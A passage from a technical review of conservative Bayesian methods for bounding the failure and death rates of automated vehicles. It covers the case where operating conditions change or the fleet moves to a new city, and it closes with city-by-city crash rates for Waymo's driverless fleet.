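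An ordinary confidence bound sets the radius, the size of the shift it allows for, to zero. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) simulated a moderate shift between the population that supplied the data and the one to which the result was applied. With a radius of zero, the bound was almost never valid, whether the sample contained 40, 150 or 600 observations. The paper also plots the bound against the radius to show how much protection each value gives.

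Instead of fixing the future profile, the assessor can build a sensitivity table for named conditions. For the earlier example of 3,000 tests in five classes, the table would show how large each class's share of the profile may become before the 95% bound exceeds a given requirement.

| Class | Share of tests | Largest share for a bound of 0.002 | Largest share for 0.005 | Largest share for 0.01 |
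|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 16% | 39% | 78% |
| 2 | 18% | 36% | 90% | any |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| 4 | 24% | 48% | any | any |
| 5 | 50% | any | any | any |

If the requirement is 0.005, the assessor only has to ask whether class 3 could exceed 1% of demands, whether class 1 could exceed 39%, and whether class 2 could make up nearly all of them. This doesn't require guessing a value of $S$. Engineers who know the plant may be able to answer these questions, and if they can't rule out class 3 exceeding 1%, the table shows where to add tests.

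Physical limits and operating rules can cap how often some conditions occur. If a fleet runs only from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. in a city where the sun is always up between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., at most a third of its operating hours are dark. An operator can also enforce a limit, for example by recalling its cars once miles driven in snow reach 5% of the month's total. The bound then depends on whether the cars recognise snow reliably, which the operator can test.

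Where no firm limit exists, an operator might use a historical extreme, such as the snowiest year in half a century, or follow Jin and colleagues in taking a high percentile of past changes. If every year were an independent draw from the same climate, the chance of breaking a fifty-year record would be 1 in 51, or about 2%, next year and about 17% over the next ten years. The assessor should add the chance of exceeding the record to the 5% chance of error in the confidence bound. A warming climate or a growing city makes the old record less relevant, and a fleet that has entered only five cities can't estimate a 99th percentile from them.

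These replies work best for the shares of named conditions. Weather records can bound the share of snow and a timetable can bound the share of darkness, but neither can be used to determine whether Houston lies within a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01 or 0.1 of Phoenix. For rare failures, this is a strong reason to prefer $S$ and a few well-chosen classes to a more general distance, even though the classes are cruder.

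## Using past evidence when the new environment is believed to be no harder

The bounds in the previous section use only the test record and limits on the future mix of conditions. Engineers usually know more. They may have verified a car's emergency-stop system, or have good reason to think that the next city is easier to drive in than the last. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor use such beliefs without inventing a complete prior distribution.

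### Two beliefs and the most pessimistic prior

Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for two values concerning the unknown failure rate $q$. The first is the probability $\theta$ that $q$ is no higher than $\varepsilon$, the level the engineers aimed for. An assessor might estimate $\theta$ from the fraction of similar systems, verified in the same way, that later turned out as good as intended. The second is a tiny lower bound $q_{\min}$ on $q$, which exists because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is.

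Infinitely many priors fit these two statements. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that $q$ is at most $p$, a limit somewhat higher than $\varepsilon$, after $n$ miles without a failure. To find the lowest probability of this claim that any of the priors allows, imagine a pessimist distributing the belief. The share $\theta$ has to go at or below $\varepsilon$. Within that range a clean record is least probable at $\varepsilon$ itself, so belief placed there gains the least from the evidence. The pessimist puts nothing between $\varepsilon$ and $p$, since that would count in favour of the claim. The remaining $1-\theta$ goes just above $p$, because among the rates that break the limit, that is where a clean record is most probable. The worst prior therefore has only two points, and Bayes' rule gives

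$$P(q\le p \mid n \text{ clean miles}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

If $p$ is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, $\varepsilon$ is a hundredth of that, and $\theta$ is 90%, then the chance of driving 69 million miles without a death is about 99% at $\varepsilon$ and 47% at $p$. The posterior probability is then (0.9 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.47), or 95%. The classical calculation required 275 million miles. With $\theta$ at only 10%, reaching a posterior probability of 95% takes 476 million miles. No number of miles supports a limit below $\varepsilon$, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates that low.

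After a single death, the most pessimistic prior moves the share $\theta$ down to $q_{\min}$. A death is almost impossible at that failure rate, so the record is strong evidence against that value. With $q_{\min}$ at $10^{-15}$, as Zhao and colleagues assume, the formula for one death requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million. With $q_{\min}$ at $10^{-12}$, it requires about 920 million. The classical method requires about 435 million. The choice of $q_{\min}$ therefore has a large effect on the required mileage after the first death, though it hardly matters before then, and few assessors could defend one value over another.

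A prior that is pessimistic for one question can be optimistic for another. An assessor may want the posterior mean failure rate as well as the confidence in a limit. The worst-case prior for that mean also has two points, but the upper one moves as miles accumulate. After 10 million clean miles, with $\theta$ still at 90%, the upper point is at about 10 deaths per 100 million miles and the mean is 0.40. An assessor who reused the earlier prior, with its upper point fixed at the human rate, would report 0.11.

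It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and calculate confidence from the worst prior for the expected rate. After 100 million failure-free miles, the upper point of that prior has fallen to 1.05, slightly below the human rate, so it would give 100% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The correct worst case is 96%. Zhao and colleagues plotted both errors, and these figures follow from their formulas. Each new question, such as the chance of getting through a limited period without a failure, needs its own proof of the worst prior.

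### Carrying a record from one city to another

Suppose a car has driven safely in city A, and its operator believes that city B is probably no harder. Under the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, A's record can't support a claim about B, because past use counts only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, considered this too strict, since a small change usually leaves the record only a little less relevant. It is hard to say how much less, and the answer depends on exactly what "probably no harder" means.

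Write $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the failure rates in the two cities. Zhao and colleagues use the plainest version,

$$P(q_B \le q_A) = \varphi ,$$

and keep the belief $\theta$ for city A only. The worst prior now has three points. With probability $\varphi+\theta-1$, both rates equal $\varepsilon$. With probability $1-\theta$, both are just above $p$. The remaining probability, $1-\varphi$, is the doubt about the premise, and a pessimist uses it in the most harmful way: A is almost perfect, with rate $q_{\min}$, and B is just above the limit. After $n_A$ clean miles in A and $n_B$ in B, the confidence in B is

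$$\frac{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{(\varphi+\theta-1)(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-q_{\min})^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}} .$$

If the assessor is certain that B is no harder, the formula adds the miles from the two cities, and 69 million clean miles in A are enough for 95% confidence in B. With $\varphi$ at 99%, the car also needs about 19 million clean miles in B. With $\varphi$ at 80%, it needs about 170 million, far more than were needed in A. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that A met the engineering goal but has stated no such belief about B, only that B is probably no worse than A.

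Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, use a similar premise, that a new program is probably no worse than the one it replaces. They calculate the new program's expected failure rate, not the confidence that the rate is below a limit, and they count only the new program's operation as new evidence. Their results therefore aren't comparable with the mileages above.

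Salako and colleagues assume the belief $\theta$ for both cities and state the improvement in two ways. The first is a joint claim, $P(q_B\le q_A \text{ and } q_A\le\alpha)=\varphi$, that B is no harder and A's rate is at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha=1$, the condition on A's rate always holds and the claim reduces to $P(q_B\le q_A)=\varphi$. The second divides A's possible rates into three ranges (up to $\varepsilon$, from $\varepsilon$ to $\alpha$, and above $\alpha$) and requires that B be no harder with probability $\varphi$ within each.

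The table uses their values: $\varphi$ is 95%, $\theta$ is 90%, the limit is $10^{-8}$ deaths per mile and the goal is $10^{-10}$. For a car that has not yet driven a mile in B, it gives the confidence that B meets the limit, calculated from their formulas. In the last column, $\alpha$ equals the limit.

| Clean miles in A | Plain premise, goal believed for A only | Plain premise, goal believed for both | Premise within three ranges, goal believed for both |
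|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 75.5 million | 89.7% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| 500 million | 94.1% | 94.1% | 94.4% |
| 10 billion | 86.2% | 86.2% | 87.2% |
| 50 billion | 10.3% | 10.3% | 11.3% |

The differences between the columns are modest, but confidence changes oddly down each one. In the last two columns, the assessor starts out 90% sure of B, and one failure-free mile in A lowers that to 89.5%. Confidence then rises to about 94% as A's record grows, but collapses when the record becomes very large.

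Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, traced both effects to the worst prior, which includes a small probability that A fails on every mile while B is good. The first clean mile in A rules out that case, which lowers confidence in B. After billions of clean miles, A is almost certainly close to perfect, but the worst prior pairs such an A with a B that is slightly worse than the limit allows.

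Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to such a pairing. Few assessors would hold exactly that belief, but a milder version is sensible. If a fleet's record in one city is far better than its engineers expected, the cars may be excellent, or the city may be unusually easy. If the city is unusually easy, the next one is more likely to be harder.

To exclude the collapse, Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues require that

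$$P(q_B\le q_A \mid q_A \in I)=\varphi \quad\text{for every range } I .$$

In words, B is no harder with the same probability however safe or unsafe A turns out to be. They call this unconditional improvement. They solved it only for the limit in which A's clean record grows without end, where the confidence in B is

$$\frac{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}}{\varphi(1-\varepsilon)^{n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-p)^{n_B}} .$$

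This is the two-point formula for a single city with $\varphi$ in place of $\theta$. With the values in the table, an endless clean record in A therefore has the same effect as raising the initial confidence in B from 90% to 95%. If a regulator demanded 99%, the car would then need about 167 million clean miles in B, compared with 242 million if the assessor ignored A. But even an endless clean record in A cannot make up for a weak argument that B is no harder.

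### Slow crowded streets and fast empty roads

For a changed mix of conditions, there is a simple way to justify unconditional improvement. Let $w_i$ and $w_i'$ be the shares of condition $i$ in A and B, with conditional failure rates $q_i$ that stay the same. Salako and colleagues point out that if A has more of the harder conditions, then

$$q_B=\sum_i w_i' q_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i q_i = q_A$$

whatever the rates are. More precisely, it is enough that no condition whose share grows has a higher rate than any condition whose share shrinks. The assessor needs only the ranking of the conditions, and the remaining doubt is that the ranking is wrong or that some $q_i$ has changed. The source of the ranking matters. Known limits of the hardware can support it for this particular system. Experience with other systems supports only the weaker claim that the rate is lower on average, for which none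 of the results above was derived.

A new environment can have fewer crashes per mile but more deaths. Suppose a fleet moves from slow, crowded streets to fast, empty roads, which most people would call easier and where crashes may be rarer. With invented numbers, say the car has two crashes per million miles on the streets, one in 500 of them fatal, and 0.5 crashes per million miles on the fast roads, one in 30 of them fatal. The crash rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level, but the death rate rises from 0.4 to about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average.

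The belief $\varphi$ has to refer to the same kind of failure as the claim. If an assessor is 99% sure that the fast roads are no harder in terms of crashes, but uses that figure in a claim about deaths, they would ask for 19 million extra miles. At the true rate, the car has about a 73% chance of covering those miles without a death. If it did, the assessor would announce 95% confidence in a limit that the car doesn't meet.

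One could apply the premise only to the crash rate and bound severity separately. If the crash rate on fast roads is no higher than the two per million miles seen on the streets, and at most one crash in 30 is fatal there, the death rate is at most 6.7 per 100 million miles. This bound is valid, but it is four times the true rate and too high to support the claim.

Even the ranking by crashes is uncertain. An empty motorway is easy for people but may not be for a car that relies on sensors. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a car needs about eight times as much at 70 miles per hour as at 25. Its sensors must therefore recognise obstacles much farther away, which driving on slow streets never tests. A's record includes no fast roads, so the assessor has to rank them without any data.

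### How much to doubt the argument itself

All these methods express doubt as a probability, $1-\theta$ or $1-\varphi$, and that probability can matter more than the engineering. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives an invented example about airliners. Suppose that 90% of newly certified models have at most one accident in ten million flights, as their makers claim, but 10% turn out to have one in a hundred. Someone who boards a new model, knowing nothing else about it, accepts a risk of up to

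$$0.9\times10^{-7}+0.1\times10^{-2}\approx10^{-3}.$$

Almost all of that comes from the 10% of models for which the claim is wrong, so proving a rate of $10^{-9}$ for the good models would not change the answer.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, get a similar result even with 99% confidence in a rate of $10^{-9}$. If the rate could be $10^{-3}$ when that claim is wrong, the bound is about $10^{-5}$, ten thousand times the claimed rate. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where careful safety assessments were badly wrong.

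The same arithmetic applies to a fleet that moves to a new city. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the death rate in city B meets the goal of 0.0109 per 100 million miles, but allows a 5% chance that it is ten times the human rate. The expected rate is about 0.56, roughly half the human rate and fifty times the goal. Halving the 5% chance would cut the expected rate almost in half, whereas a goal half as high would lower it by less than 1%.

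Safe operation reduces this kind of risk quickly at first, because a rate of one in a hundred would soon cause an accident, and each accident-free flight makes it less likely that the model is one of the bad ones. But if the assessor keeps $10^{-2}$ as the bad case, the calculation stops being cautious, for the reason given earlier. After 1,000 safe flights such a rate is hardly credible, and using it gives a risk of about $1.5\times10^{-7}$. A rate of one in a thousand is still quite credible and gives a bound about 260 times higher. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out how the bad case must change as evidence accumulates. The middle column of the table applies that method to Strigini's example.

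| Accident-free flights | Highest expected risk per flight | With a backup claim of $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0\times10^{-3}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 100 | $3.9\times10^{-4}$ | $1.0\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1,000 | $3.9\times10^{-5}$ | $9.2\times10^{-6}$ |
| 10,000 | $4.0\times10^{-6}$ | $4.0\times10^{-6}$ |
| 100,000 | $4.9\times10^{-7}$ | $4.9\times10^{-7}$ |
| 1,000,000 | $1.4\times10^{-7}$ | $1.4\times10^{-7}$ |

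The last column shows the effect of what Strigini calls a backup claim. The assessor can't rule out that the claim of $10^{-7}$ is wrong, but has separate evidence that the rate is at most $10^{-4}$ even if it is. The table treats this backup claim as certain, which is optimistic. The backup claim cuts the initial risk a hundredfold and stops mattering after about 10,000 flights. The table shows why regulators are right to like such evidence, even though it would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. For a fleet entering a new city, the equivalent might be evidence that the emergency-stop system limits the death rate even if the roads are much harder than expected.

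The 10% and the $10^{-2}$ are still guesses. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. Until someone does this for automated vehicles, the bound for the first weeks in a new city will depend largely on the assessor's guess about their own fallibility.

### Popov's comparison

Popov objects that all methods that use a single failure rate, including conservative Bayesian inference, become too optimistic when the mix of conditions changes. He tested this on the earlier example of five cars that drive 500 miles without an accident. Half of those miles are in two conditions that each had a share of only 10% in the prior profile. The table compares conservative Bayesian inference with his model, which sorts the miles by condition. The fourth column is a recalculation explained below.

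| Limit on accidents per mile | Probability before the 500 miles | Conservative inference, as Popov applied it | Conservative inference, with $\theta$ matched to $\varepsilon$ | Miles sorted by condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.002 | 41.2% | 53.6% | 4.6% | 36.1% |
| 0.003 | 82.1% | 92.6% | 7.3% | 76.3% |

By Popov's figures, the supposedly conservative method gives more optimistic results than his at every limit, and its result at 0.003 is slightly above the 91.2% from ordinary Bayesian updating with pooled miles. A true worst case can't be higher than the result from any prior it covers, so that number must be wrong.

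The error is in the value of $\theta$. Popov set the goal $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 throughout, and his prior gives a probability of only 2.8% that the rate is that low. But for the limits of 0.002 and 0.003 he set $\theta$ to 41.2% and 82.1%, the probabilities of meeting those limits. With $\theta$ at 2.8% in all three rows, the theorem gives the much lower figures in the fourth column.

This weakens his numbers more than his argument. An assessor could instead set $\varepsilon$ at the limit, with the matching $\theta$ of 41.2% or 82.1%. Failure-free miles then don't change the worst case, and both figures are still higher than the results with sorted miles. At worst, a clean record has no effect on a single-rate method's result. The result can't become more pessimistic when the cars move to harder roads, because the method has no information about which roads they drove on.

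Popov also tried a record with two accidents in the 500 miles. The conservative probability of meeting the limit of 0.001 fell to about one in a million, compared with 2.2% in his model, and he considers such extreme sensitivity a reason to doubt the method's practical value. The cause is the same as in the example of one death: the pessimist moves all belief in a good rate down to $q_{\min}$, here $10^{-5}$, where two accidents in 500 miles are nearly impossible. (His figures for ordinary pooled updating with two accidents are identical to those without any, apparently a copying error.)

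The main criticism can be answered by pointing out that the single-rate theorem didn't apply to Popov's example, because the mix changed. Zhao and colleagues state as a premise that a finished version of the car operates in unchanging conditions, and they developed the two-city theorem for changing conditions. The method is conservative about priors, but nobody has proved that it is conservative when the model of the road is wrong. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, have since shown how to include doubts about whether test results are independent and identically distributed. An assessor still needs some information about how future driving will differ from past driving.

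The reply is mathematically correct, but the practical danger remains because an operator who logs only total miles and accidents can't tell if the premise has failed. Popov notes that the operator could record the mix separately as a check, and asks why the calculation shouldn't then use it too.

### One condition at a time

One compromise is to apply conservative inference to each condition separately. If the failure rate is below the limit in every condition, it is below the limit for any mix of them, so a change of profile cannot make the claim false.

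This takes far more driving. Suppose there are five conditions, the assessor is 90% sure that each meets the engineering goal, and beliefs about different conditions are independent. To be 95% sure that all five are below the human death rate, the assessor needs about 99% confidence in each. That takes 222 million clean miles per condition, or 1.1 billion in total, compared with 69 million when the miles are pooled. The classical method of the previous section requires 275 million per condition, so the prior beliefs reduce the required miles by only about a fifth.

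Rare conditions don't need such strict limits. If snow will never make up more than 1% of the miles, a rate in snow of up to ten times the human rate adds at most a tenth of the human rate to the total. About 22 million snowy miles are enough for 99% confidence in that limit. The claim then depends again on a cap on the share of snow, which is easier to support than a belief about a whole city.

The weakest part of this scheme is the assumption that doubts about the five conditions are independent. If the 90% belief in every condition comes from the same emergency-stop system, one flaw in that system could make the car unsafe in all five. The prior chance that all five conditions miss the goal together is one in 100,000 with independent doubts, but one in ten with a single shared doubt. Assuming independence when the doubt is shared therefore greatly understates the risk that the car is dangerous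 everywhere. The same assumption is cautious for the claim that every condition meets its limit, because the prior chance of that is 59% with independent doubts and 90% with a shared one.

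## Confidence in a limited period of future operation

The methods so far support claims about a failure rate, and for deaths they need tens or hundreds of millions of miles without one. A regulator deciding whether fifty cars may run for another year has a narrower question, which is how likely they are to have an accident in that year. An insurer setting next year's premium needs the same probability. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) argue in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that the practical concern is whether any accident will happen in the next period of operation, and that the rate is only a means of working this out.

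Forecasting from a bound on the accident rate can be far too pessimistic. After $N$ accident-free miles, the 95% bound is about $3/N$, and at exactly that rate the chance of another $N$ accident-free miles is only 5%. But the vehicle may have no dangerous fault, in which case it will drive any number of miles without an accident. The forecast by Bishop and colleagues accounts for that possibility. It covers only accidents caused by design faults, so the risks from burst tyres and other people's reckless driving have to be assessed separately.

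### From a clean record to a forecast

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, derived the forecast using conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous fault and hence a failure rate of zero. With probability $1-P$, the system has an unknown failure rate $q$ above zero. They proved that the most pessimistic prior puts all the remaining probability on a single value of $q$.

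Suppose that the system has operated for an amount $T$ without an accident, and we want the probability $C$ that it will operate for a further $kT$ without one. Write $x=(1-q)^T$ for the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past period. Its chance of surviving both periods is $x^{k+1}$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$C=\frac{P+(1-P)\,x^{k+1}}{P+(1-P)\,x}.$$

If $x$ is close to 1, even a faulty system hardly ever fails. If $x$ is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so this one is probably sound. The worst case lies in between, where setting the derivative to zero gives $C=(k+1)x^k$.

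With $P=0.9$ and a future period five times as long as the past one, the worst $x$ is about 0.69, and $C$ is (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.108) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.69), or 0.94. The worst case is therefore a faulty system with a 69% chance of surviving the past period but only a 16% chance of surviving the next one.

Solving the two equations for the prior gives

$$\frac{P}{1-P}=\frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\left(\frac{C}{k+1}\right)^{1/k}.$$

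For $C=0.95$ and $k=5$, the right-hand side is about 10.95, so $P$ must be about 0.92. A prior of 0.9 supports 95% confidence for only about three times the past period. (Bishop and colleagues pair 0.9 with five times in their running text, but their table has the correct values, some of which appear below.)

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
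|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The failure-free record adds a lot of confidence to short forecasts but almost none to long ones. When the future period is as long as the past one, the record reduces the risk of failure from 18% to 5%. When the future period is a hundred times as long, reaching the same 5% requires the assessor to have been nearly 95% sure of the system before it ran.

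Using the worst case also avoids relying on a prior that only looks cautious. An assessor might assume that a faulty system's failure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so it fails on half of all demands on average. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that this prior leads to optimistic forecasts, because a few clean demands rule out most of those rates. With $P=0.9$ and 1,000 clean demands, it gives a 99.99% chance of no failures in the next 5,000, compared with 94% in the worst case.

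### Fleets that grow

For a fleet of constant size, calendar time is proportional to the amount of operation. With $k=5$, two failure-free months support a forecast for the remaining ten months of a one-year pilot. If we instead always forecast one year ahead, our confidence that the next year will be failure-free grows with each year without failures. With a prior of 0.9, this confidence is 97% after one failure-free year and 99% after five.

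A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, the fleet's size is proportional to the time $t$ since production began, and its total operation is proportional to $t^2$. The forecast covers a total of $(k+1)$ times the past operation, so the time $h$ that it reaches ahead satisfies

$$(t+h)^2=(k+1)\,t^2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad h=\left(\sqrt{k+1}-1\right)t .$$

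For $k=5$, this is about 1.45 times the elapsed time, whatever the production rate. (For $k=10$ it is 2.32; *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), the first version of the paper, printed 3.58.)

After five clean years, the forecast reaches about 7.2 years ahead. If the company then doubles production, the forecast shortens to 5.8 years. If it quadruples production, the forecast shortens to 4.5 years and takes about three more clean years to return to 7.2. A company that plans such an increase should include it in the forecast from the start. In this example, the forecast extends past the expansion date by the time the fleet is just over two years old.

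The forecast period of operation drops most abruptly when a pilot ends. Bishop and colleagues give the example of five vehicles that run for 24 months without an accident. Those 120 vehicle-months support confidence in another 600, which would last the five vehicles ten years. But if ten new vehicles then enter service every month, the 600 vehicle-months last only about ten months. Adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the forecast at about 15 months or more.

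### A different mix of conditions

These results assume that future operation has the same mix of conditions as the record. The next step assumes instead that the new mix multiplies the failure rate by at most the scale factor $S$ derived earlier. Bishop and colleagues mention robust bounds as a possible extension but don't work one out, so this step is an inference from their model, not a published result.

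Let $q$ be a faulty system's rate in the old mix and $q'$ its rate in the new one, so that $q\ge q'/S$. When rates are small, the chance that such a system survived the past period is

$$(1-q)^T\approx e^{-qT}\le e^{-q'T/S}.$$

The higher this chance, the weaker the evidence a failure-free record gives against the system being faulty, so a conservative prediction uses its upper limit, the chance of surviving an amount $T/S$ of operation in the new mix. The old record therefore counts as only $T/S$ of operation in the new mix, and the future operation it supports shrinks from $kT$ to $kT/S$. Any failure-free operation in the new mix counts in full.

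The table shows how far ahead one clean year reaches with $k=5$, if the mix changes at the end of that year.

| $S$ | Constant fleet | Fleet growing at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 2 | 2.5 years | 0.87 years |
| 5 | 1 year | 0.41 years |
| 10 | 0.5 years | 0.22 years |

An operator could also keep the five-year forecast for the constant fleet and accept less confidence. With $S=5$, confidence falls only from 95% to about 93%, because most of it came from the prior. This is reasonable only if the prior still applies in the new mix. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that a claim of no faults carries over to a new use only if the range of demands and the required responses are the same. For example, a car with no dangerous fault on dry roads may well have one on ice.

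Seasonal changes alone can shorten the forecast or rule it out. In the pilot, two failure-free months supported a forecast for the next ten. Suppose 10% of the miles in those two months were on wet roads, the share then rises to 30%, and no other condition grows by a larger factor. Then $S$ is 3 and the forecast reaches just over three months. If the record contains no snow and the coming winter will bring some, $S$ is infinite and the record alone supports no forecast that includes the winter.

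When the new season is probably easier, the assessor can use a belief that it is no worse, as in the previous section. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) does this in an example where the share of adverse driving situations falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. But the paper derives confidence in a limit on the failure rate, which can't be inserted directly into the forecast above.

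### A closed mine and a public road

Bishop and colleagues contrast two extremes, a small fleet of automated trucks in an open-cast mine and a car sold to millions of people for use on any road.

The forecast requires a credible chance that the system has no dangerous fault. A mining truck might have a simple safety monitor that brakes whenever it detects an obstacle ahead, and engineers might verify it thoroughly. The driving software of a consumer car depends on machine learning and handles far more complicated situations, so Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that it is free of faults.

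Even for simple systems, it is hard to justify a confidence of, say, 0.9 that the system is fault-free. An assessor might cite similar products from the same company that seemed fault-free, but years of operation without failure can't prove that they were. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, 2014) proposes experiments to test whether following a safety standard justifies this kind of confidence.

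For a complex system, the assessor can replace the belief that there is no dangerous fault with a belief that the failure rate is below some very low limit. Bishop and colleagues illustrate this with a consumer car. The assessor is 80% sure that its accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence in each further stage of testing. For these values, the table in their paper gives $k=3$. One test car drives 10,000 km in the first month, three cars drive in the second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months without an accident support another 39 vehicle-months, which is 4.3 months of driving for the nine cars.

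The approximation is good for about the first 100 vehicle-months. Over those million kilometres, a car exactly at the limit would have a 1% chance of an accident, which is small compared with the 10% that the assessor tolerates. But the formula can't justify operation in the first month, because without a record the worst-case forecast is no better than the prior of 80%. Somebody has to accept a higher risk for that month or reduce it in another way, for example with a safety driver.

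A fixed limit eventually makes the forecast useless. If the assessor's limit is one failure in 1,000 demands, the forecast probability of no failures in the next 1,000 demands can never exceed 37%, even after a billion demands without failure. The developer would need other evidence, such as simulation or further verification, to justify lowering the limit as the fleet grows.

The system also has to stay the same. Mine operators usually avoid changing safety-critical functions, whereas car makers update their software often. If each update is at least as safe as the previous version, the old record remains usable and conservative, but this assumption needs its own justification. Mine operators can also keep $S$ low by restricting traffic and stopping work in bad weather, while nobody has that much control over public roads.

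Finally, the formula treats accidents on different trips as independent. Bishop and colleagues consider this tolerable when accidents are rare, though they warn that a single test car can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a related claim, that a safety monitor makes the wrong decision at most 1% of the time. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, worst-case confidence in that claim rises at first as correct decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run without errors may only mean that conditions stayed easy. This may be a minor worry for a mine where vehicles drive the same routes every day, but a city fleet can easily spend its first six months in good weather.

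### After the first accident

A single accident caused by the design reduces the forecast to zero. The accident proves that the failure rate isn't zero, so the probability of a zero failure rate falls from $P$ to zero. The assessor has not specified how bad a faulty system might be, so the pessimist can assume that it fails almost every time.

Strigini and Povyakalo defend this result on the grounds that when a supposedly fault-free product fails, its makers normally withdraw it and look for the fault. The repaired product is a new system that needs a new prior. This makes sense for the mine, where the operator expects no such accident in the trucks' working life.

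The method doesn't work for a large fleet of consumer cars, because even acceptably safe cars will have accidents. At a rate of one accident per 100 million kilometres, the chance of at least one is about 10% after 10 million kilometres and 50% after 70 million. Ten thousand cars that each drive 10,000 km a month would cover 70 million kilometres in three weeks. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for the early period of such a fleet's operation, and they left the case of a few accidents to later work.

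*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) has since solved part of this problem. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into at least three ranges and states a probability for each. After a failure, the probability stated for the lowest range no longer helps, for the same reason as in the earlier example of one death. Any remaining confidence comes from the probability stated for the middle range, which represents a system that is very reliable but not perfect.

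The example divides failure rates into three ranges: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The assessor gives each range the probability it would have if all failure rates from 0 to 1 were equally likely. The table shows how many demands the system must face in total before the assessor can claim a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46 correctly.

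| Failures so far | Demands needed if all rates are equally likely | Demands needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Recovery after a failure is therefore possible, but no amount of failure-free operation would be enough if the middle range extended above about one in 4,600. The calculation also assumes that repairs do not change the system. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright showing that this is more cautious than fixing the fault and restarting the count.

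The amount of further evidence an assessor needs after a failure also depends on how detailed the accident log is. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad considered a safety monitor that can fail by missing a hazard or by intervening unnecessarily. After about 900 billion clean decisions and one failure, the assessor wants to regain 95% confidence in a limit on the monitor's failure rate. This takes about 10 trillion further clean decisions if the log records which kind of failure occurred, roughly a thousand times as many as if it doesn't. The calculation based on the less detailed log is more optimistic, although both use conservative Bayesian inference. Pooling miles had a similar effect in Popov's example. If the assessor can't justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure separately, no number of clean decisions is enough. All these figures hold only until the next significant software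 update or change of environment.

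## What has happened to vehicles in new cities, weather and traffic

Waymo has been expanding its driverless taxi service to new cities since 2020 and is the only operator that publishes its driverless mileage, so almost everything known about crash rates after such expansions comes from its fleet. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, about 100 million more than its December 2025 total.

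### Crash rates by city

The table includes crashes that injured anyone on ordinary streets, but not on freeways. The rates cover all driverless miles up to June 2026. The last column gives an estimate of how often human drivers would have had such crashes on the same parts of each city's road network.

| City | Million miles by December 2025 | Million miles by June 2026 | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
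|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 68.6 | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 53.5 | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 37.9 | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 10.7 | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | not listed | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 170.7 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

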